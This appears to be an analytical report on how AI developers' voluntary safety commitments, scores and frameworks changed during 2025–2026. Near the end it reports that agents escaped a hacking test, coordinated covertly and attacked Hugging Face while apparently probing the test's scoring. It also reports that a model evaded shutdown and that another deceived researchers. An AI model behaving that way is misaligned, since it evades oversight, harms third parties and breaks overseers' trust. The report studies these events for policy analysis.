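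The 16 signatories averaged 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year later, scored 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten signatories averaged 41 per cent.

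Signing early probably didn't cause the higher scores. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Some commitments, such as protecting model weights, also suited the later signatories poorly because they mostly don't develop models.

Companies scored best on commitments that were easy to demonstrate. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven published no evidence that they protected their model weights from theft, although some secrecy is sensible there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government. Developers therefore gave no public evidence for about half of their promises even while the threat of regulation was high, which limits how far visible effort could fall in 2025.

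### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its first scorecard, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024. It followed with *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July 2025, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) in December 2025, and *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026.

For each edition, the institute's staff gather public documents and send every company a survey. A panel of mostly academics then grades the companies from A+ to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI more capable than humans), governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them.

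| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Change since Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | Nov 27, 2024 | June 24, 2025 | Nov 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 | |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 | |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
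| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| Average of these five | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 | −0.08 |

The index also covers Chinese companies and, since July 2026, the French developer Mistral, which came last with 0.33 despite the European Union's AI law.

At face value, these scores contradict the theory. The five developers' average rose by almost half a point in the months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and in mid-2026 it was still well above its starting level. The latest edition cannot show whether effort recovered when the threat returned, because its evidence stops nine days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute still listed that edition as current on its home page in early December 2026.

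The three leaders' scores barely changed in the July 2026 edition, although Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented it as a decline. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, which put it below the C+ boundary of 2.3. If five reviewers grade a domain, one of them can cause a change of that size by grading a company one letter lower.

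The decline that Axios reported was in promises. According to the July 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The grades hardly reflect this. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2024 the institute had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. Since 2025 it has used four broad indicators for frameworks, so a developer can make up for a lost pause commitment by describing its risks in more detail. The index is therefore poor at detecting the loss of the promises that the theory expects developers to drop first.

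### What produced the rise in 2025

Most of the three leaders' gains between the first two editions came in the information-sharing domain. Anthropic's grade there rose from D+ to A−, OpenAI's from D− to B, and Google DeepMind's from D to B. But the institute replaced most of the questions between editions, so the higher grades may be weak evidence of any change in what developers disclosed. In 2024 it asked about lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and the companies' scores on Stanford's transparency index. In 2025 it asked instead whether developers published their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model, and whether they reported to a G7 scheme.

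Risk assessment is a better guide to safety effort. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. Its six indicators have stayed essentially the same since July 2025, and four of them date from 2024.

| Grade for risk assessment | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
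| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D | D− |

These grades were flat or slightly down in the first half of 2025, rose for four of the five developers by the end of the year, and then fell part of the way back. All five developers ended at or above their starting grades. If the weaker threat of regulation led them to cut back on testing, the cut was too small or too well hidden for the panel to notice.

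Scores in other domains reflect events as well as effort. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C− between July and December 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributed the general drop in that domain largely to "recent horrific incidents involving ChatGPT". Such harm can come to light long after the decisions that led to it, so the date of the drop is weak evidence of when effort changed.

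### Safety reports and the timing of tests

The number of developers reporting serious safety tests did not fall between December 2024 and July 2026. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Reviewers had praised the same three in December 2024, when xAI had published no substantive pre-release tests. These three still led in July 2026. By then Meta had added internal and external tests, and xAI reported some, though with what a reviewer called "gaping holes".

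A report can still come long after a model is first used, because employees often use a model before the public does. According to the July 2026 edition, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and those tests finished after a period of broad use within the company. None of these measures covers how long testers had, so a developer could halve that time and still publish a report on the day of release.

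### Stanford's transparency index

The series that fell is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
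| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports and six by the researchers | 41 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new procedure, which let companies include previously unpublished facts in their reports. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators.

The 17-point fall that followed is consistent with the theory, but the researchers had also rewritten the test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the industry changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. It also made several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for roughly describing what its model could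 do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large.

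Following individual companies avoids that problem. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Mistral, a French company, lost 37, more than any of these, and a policy change in Washington is unlikely to be the reason. Two American companies, IBM and Writer, improved under the stricter test, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Both sell mainly to businesses, whereas the theory predicts the largest drop at the developers that a frontier AI law would have bound.

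Many of the indicators also have little to do with safety. Companies scored worst on the resources behind their models, such as training data and computing power, where they averaged 9 points out of 34. Developers have commercial reasons to hide these resources, and copyright lawsuits have added a legal reason. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

The 2025 edition includes five of the largest developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Firms would behave this way if the public cared mainly about whether every firm took part, as Malhotra and colleagues' survey experiments suggest.

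### Who grades, and against what comparison

The Future of Life Institute wants binding rules. Its president, Max Tegmark, said "self-regulation simply isn't working" when the July 2025 edition appeared, and Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the next set of poor grades on a lack of regulation. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules. One of its regular reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

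Graders with these views may mark voluntary effort harshly, which is a reason to distrust the low level of the scores. There is less reason to distrust their direction, since a panel that is equally harsh every year would not create a trend, and the rise in 2025 even went against the institute's case for a law. But some indicators also measure political positions. A developer can lose credit for how it engages with proposed safety laws, or for declining to endorse the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which is one of the institute's own projects. A company that lobbied harder after January 2025 could therefore score worse even if its safety testing had not changed.

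The panel's membership changed with every edition, and only Revanur, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj served on every panel. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the trend from only those four members' grades.

A larger weakness is that only one edition predates January 2025, so it is impossible to tell whether the later rise continued an earlier one. That edition also includes evidence from after Newsom's veto and Trump's election, so early cutbacks in safety effort may already have lowered the baseline.

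Chinese developers might serve as a comparison group, because American law threatened them much less. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, scored 1.11, 0.62, 1.12 and 0.88 in the four editions. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. The December 2025 edition gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation, which may explain why both companies' scores rose, but the next edition did the same and the scores fell. These swings are as large as the American developers' rise after January 2025, so that rise could easily come from the method too. Between the last two editions, the three Chinese companies lost 0.30 points on average and the five American ones lost 0.08, so there is no sign of a decline specific to American developers.

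### The movements that hold up

xAI's drop in 2026 is too large to dismiss. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition, and it put the two new ones in a domain where xAI already had an F. But xAI had also stopped answering the survey, while Meta, the only one of the five to gain, had started. Survey answers earn credit in themselves and give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so part of both changes may be paperwork. Two companies under the same federal policy also moved in opposite directions, which points to choices within each company.

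More developers now have a safety framework. All five developers promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by that December. Meta and xAI followed in 2025, after the threat of federal rules had receded. A change of panel or grading scale can't explain this increase, because it is a count of published frameworks. The increase is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that the threat of regulation drives voluntary safety effort, unless state or foreign rules explain it.

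Meta and OpenAI fell behind their competitors in disclosure. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all wrote their own reports for Stanford in both 2024 and 2025 and faced the same new indicators, but Meta and OpenAI lost far more points than the other two. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Weaker political pressure could be the reason, but so could stronger competition, which gives companies more reason to withhold information.

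Human uplift trials, an expensive kind of test, seem to have become less common. In these trials, researchers measure whether people do better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, when they have an AI model to help them. In December 2024, reviewers singled out OpenAI's uplift studies. By July 2025, Anthropic was running the only trials of biological risk with human participants, and in July 2026 the panel found none at any company for the models it examined. Of all the changes in these scores, this one comes closest to the theory's prediction that costly work would fall before publications did. But developers may instead have run fewer trials because they learn less from confirming a danger once they have assumed that their models could help an attacker and added safeguards.

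## Changes in the text of developers' safety frameworks

Safety frameworks show changes that a developer's grade can miss. Anthropic's grade held steady in 2026 even though it dropped an important promise. Developers date each version of their frameworks, so anyone can compare the wording. If developers make promises mainly to avoid regulation, the most burdensome promises should have weakened after January 2025, when the threat of regulation fell. They did weaken, but the reduced threat only partly explains the biggest change, which was Anthropic's. Meanwhile, more developers published frameworks, and some expanded theirs to cover new risks.

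| Date | Developer | Removed, loosened or made conditional | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 19, 2023 | Anthropic (1.0) | | First framework, with a pause commitment |
| Dec 18, 2023 | OpenAI | | First framework |
| Oct 15, 2024 | Anthropic (2.0) | Testing schedule and methods | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | | An update from Google DeepMind; first frameworks from Meta and xAI |
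| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic (2.1) | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards, if a rival does without them; manipulation as a critical risk | Reports on safeguards |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic (2.2) | Protection against theft by some insiders | |
| Sept 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind (3) | | Manipulation; more on misalignment and internal use |
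| Feb 24, 2026 | Anthropic (3.0) | Pause commitment | Risk reports, safety roadmap, some outside review |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind (3.1) | | Further capability levels to track |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic (3.4) | Access to unredacted risk reports for most staff | Public notice of redactions |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind. It paired levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, mainly guards against people with modest resources who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

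This commitment was looser than it sounded. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, so nobody could estimate what keeping the promise would eventually require. The policy had also always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, as an Anthropic employee points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite. The employee concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

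Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how much had changed. One quoted an earlier description of such commitments as promises to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when competitors continued developing AI. Another had already pointed out that the same text discussed escape clauses.

Anthropic first loosened its policy in October 2024, shortly after Newsom's veto and before Trump's election. It kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it moved from testing every three months to every six and dropped some fixed rules about how to test. Anthropic also admitted small breaches of the first version. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in others it had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It said the three-month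 schedule had led teams to test often instead of well. That explanation is plausible, since the changes were technical and the same version added a new danger threshold.

Two changes in spring 2025 look more like a company weakening its commitments when it was about to have to meet them. On March 31, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It activated ASL-3 safeguards that May, so it would otherwise probably have had to define the ASL-4 tests within about two months. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that its safeguards no longer had to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that misuse through a jailbreak was much more likely than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may well be right, but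 it changed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and ended the company's general commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

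The difference between Anthropic's list of recommendations for the industry and its list of plans for itself gives some idea of what it gave up. One threshold covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse, and to share ideas for detection and response with policymakers.

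Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". By April 2 it had met two of these goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security. Another new requirement is that outside experts review a risk report if it covers models past the policy's threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

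Anthropic also has a special procedure for the argument that it may go ahead because competitors' models create much of the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic relies on the argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

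Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, and most of the new requirements concern what it publishes and who checks it. Glachant's model predicts this pattern when the consequences of breaking a promise become less severe. In a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it with doing so openly before it had to break them.

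### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

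Second, Anthropic cited "an anti-regulatory political climate". Third, it said one company could hardly meet the higher safety levels alone. Its example was the highest standard for protecting model weights set by RAND, a think tank, which judged that standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Competition made the third problem worse. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in one company binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

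Anthropic describes a motive other than heading off a law, although its remark about the political climate seems to confirm the theory by linking a weaker promise to a weaker threat of regulation. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to act, and that governments would be helping to put the necessary safeguards in place by the time it reached the higher levels. A law would also have bound its competitors. When no federal law came, Anthropic faced the prospect of keeping a demanding promise alone.

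Wanting to prevent a law and wanting competitors bound by one both predict weaker promises after 2025, so the rewrite cannot show which motive was at work. The predictions differ when a law looks almost certain. A firm that only wants to prevent the law then has no reason to volunteer anything, while a firm that wants its competitors bound can promise more, because it expects them to face the same costs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a federal law with independent testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. That favours the second motive, though a company that expects a law anyway also has reason to propose one it finds acceptable.

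The timing suggests that the models' progress toward capability thresholds mattered too. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Anthropic kept its pause commitment for another thirteen months. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, which is less demanding than a pause. But the policy also had stricter levels, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them.

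The best explanation for the rewrite is therefore that, as models advanced, the promise was about to become a burden, and no law was likely to impose the same burden on competitors. The weaker threat of regulation probably contributed, but it does not explain why Anthropic acted in February 2026 and not a year earlier.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses that threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

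| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
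| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not commit to delaying in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is when a pause would lose it the most business. It would also struggle to prove that either of the first two situations applied, since both depend on what other companies are doing in private. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. It remains free to pause in other cases, and made this explicit in version 3.1 after readers found the wording unclear.

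*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that within months, in a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and was still "evaluating the implications". In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the current version, meeting the threshold triggers plans for tighter security and monitoring, but requires a delay only if one of the first two situations in the table applies.

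Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had done so by July 15, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

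Anthropic had changed the definition on July 8, a week before the date METR examined. Under the new definition, steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved hard to define. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a poor definition or avoids an inconvenient result. Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the threshold anyway, which makes it more likely that the change was a correction. On November 30 it also announced a six-week delay to its latest model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

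### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its own condition about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its first framework, introduced in December 2023, was a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two danger thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice.

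The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* took this as a sign of growing competitive pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also introduced reports on how well its safeguards work and said it would keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release.

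This change came three months after the federal retreat began, so its timing fits the theory better than the timing of Anthropic's change. But competition increased at almost the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and the model's performance surprised American companies. The clause is about competitors and doesn't mention possible legislation, which suggests that competition prompted the change. This is weak evidence, however, because a company that felt safer from regulation would have little reason to say so in its framework.

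OpenAI was also under pressure to test faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version of the framework followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Competition, a weaker threat of regulation or better tools could each explain shorter reviews.

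Together, the two companies' conditions make free-riding more damaging. In Dawson and Segerson's example, one firm keeps cutting pollution after the other stops, but here a single careless developer could give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards. If that developer also had a highly capable model, Anthropic would no longer have to match the safeguards of its more careful competitors. This is a realistic concern, since the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

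The institute also urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments. Its summary does not give dates for the weakened pledges at Google DeepMind or Meta, so they are less useful for testing the theory. But Meta published its first framework only in February 2025, so any weakening of it must have come after the threat of federal rules had receded.

### New frameworks after the federal retreat

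Some developers made new promises just as the threat of regulation was falling. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all produced one. Google DeepMind updated its existing framework.

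The developers kept a promise they had made to an international audience, and a missing framework would have been easy to notice. If American regulation had been their only reason to act, several might have let the deadline pass. Publishing a framework also costs little compared with delaying a product, and much of the drafting probably took place before January. The developers' punctuality is good evidence against the idea that voluntary effort stops as soon as the threat of regulation falls, but it does not show that they would have made the same promise in 2025. By February 2026, GovAI had counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

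In early 2025, Google also dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Wildeford. It had made the promise in 2018 after employee protests, and it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape as reasons for the reversal. A government keen on military AI and a larger market for it are more direct explanations than the weaker threat of a safety law, since employees prompted the original promise.

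### Risks that developers added or removed

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Both companies faced the same American government and were building similar models, so neither the threat of regulation nor rising capability can explain the difference. It probably reflects each company's view of the risk, or of whether a safety framework is the right place to deal with it.

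Google DeepMind also expanded its coverage of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and of models used inside the company. Google DeepMind (2025) described a fuller process for assessing risk, ending with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a new kind of capability level in some areas. It made these additions while the threat of federal regulation was low, contrary to what the simplest theory predicts. Rising capability explains them better, particularly those covering internal use, because developers were giving their models more of the work of building AI.

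Some of the later additions were not fully voluntary. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the risk that some models used only inside the company might get around human oversight. But OpenAI says that its main framework includes practices that no law requires, and Anthropic says the same of the detail in its safety roadmap. Legal deadlines therefore explain only part of the growth in these documents.

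### No return of the pause commitment

The threat of regulation partly returned in June 2026, which makes it possible to check whether developers restore promises they have weakened. Anthropic revised its policy on July 8, less than four weeks after the Commerce Department's letter, but did not restore its general commitment to pause. A month after the Democrats won Congress, its policy page, last updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current.

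This counts against the theory's prediction that effort returns when the threat does. Competition between developers had not eased, so it explains the result more easily. A hostile government is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic openly criticised the political climate in February and its new policy required it to publish more about the dangers of its models.

The test is still weak because companies need time to rewrite a framework, and one month is too short to judge their response to the midterms. The June threat also gave them little reason to change their general promises. Commerce had acted against two specific models and relented when Anthropic improved the models' safeguards, so a developer hoping to avoid the same treatment had more to gain from fixing or delaying a model than from promising to pause in future.

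## Paused training, withheld models and new pledges in 2026

A developer loses little by rewriting a safety framework, but it loses time and sales by stopping a training run or cancelling a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted such losses in 2026, mostly without any government requiring them to.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it gave up | Who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic | A general release of Mythos | Nobody |
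| Between the July break-in and August 18 | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on models meant for release | Nobody |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Nobody |
| August 7 to early September | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Its own safety framework |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Nobody |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody |

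The table leaves out Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which the Commerce Department forced, and the limits on GPT-5.6, which officials requested.

Only the first entry came before the Commerce letter of June 12. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. By August both companies were releasing some models this way, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos in the spring, and the White House started drafting an order on early access to models only after Mythos appeared. The restriction is hard to explain as a response to the threat of regulation, although Anthropic may have foreseen how officials would react if criminals got hold of the model. Restricting Mythos may also have been good for business, since partners can pay for access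 and a model too dangerous for the public attracts attention. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", as Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside a hacking test called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the attack involved compromised accounts at four services and led to a Senate investigation. California and private plaintiffs later sued.

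OpenAI's safeguards had an obvious gap because the company was already monitoring its most advanced training runs and the models its staff used, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

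This shows safety work that outsiders normally can't see, at a time when the threat of regulation was low. The theory predicts that companies will neglect such work then. But the emails are about speed, so competition explains the neglect at least as well as the weak threat does.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

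The slowdown was due partly to the break-in and partly to Astra, a new model that was not involved in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that threshold, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so this part of the slowdown may not have been wholly voluntary.

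OpenAI thus kept a demanding promise when the time came, whereas Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February before having to honour it. OpenAI's promise was easier to keep because work could resume as soon as the safeguards were ready. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by September 1 the company had confirmed that Astra was past the threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI launched Astra within about ten days.

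The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This continuing expense is probably better evidence of the company's priorities than a two-week pause. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge was unimpressed and called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" (quoted by tbreak).

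A second incident led to a broader pause. On September 20, a research model that should have been offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot while working on a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a new run.

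The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. By then the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and had built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,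 cheated, and accessed apps*).

Nobody outside OpenAI had ordered the cancellation, and the company gave up what should have been a large improvement in how well its models work unsupervised. But it also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them, and another incident like the Hugging Face one would have been ruinous for a company already under investigation. OpenAI also had a replacement ready by November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

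The pauses did not stop OpenAI from launching products, either: it released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September 20 escape, while training was suspended. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so popular. If OpenAI could use the idle training computers to serve customers, the September pause hurt its business less than it would have in a month with lower demand.

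### Calls to slow down, and their conditions

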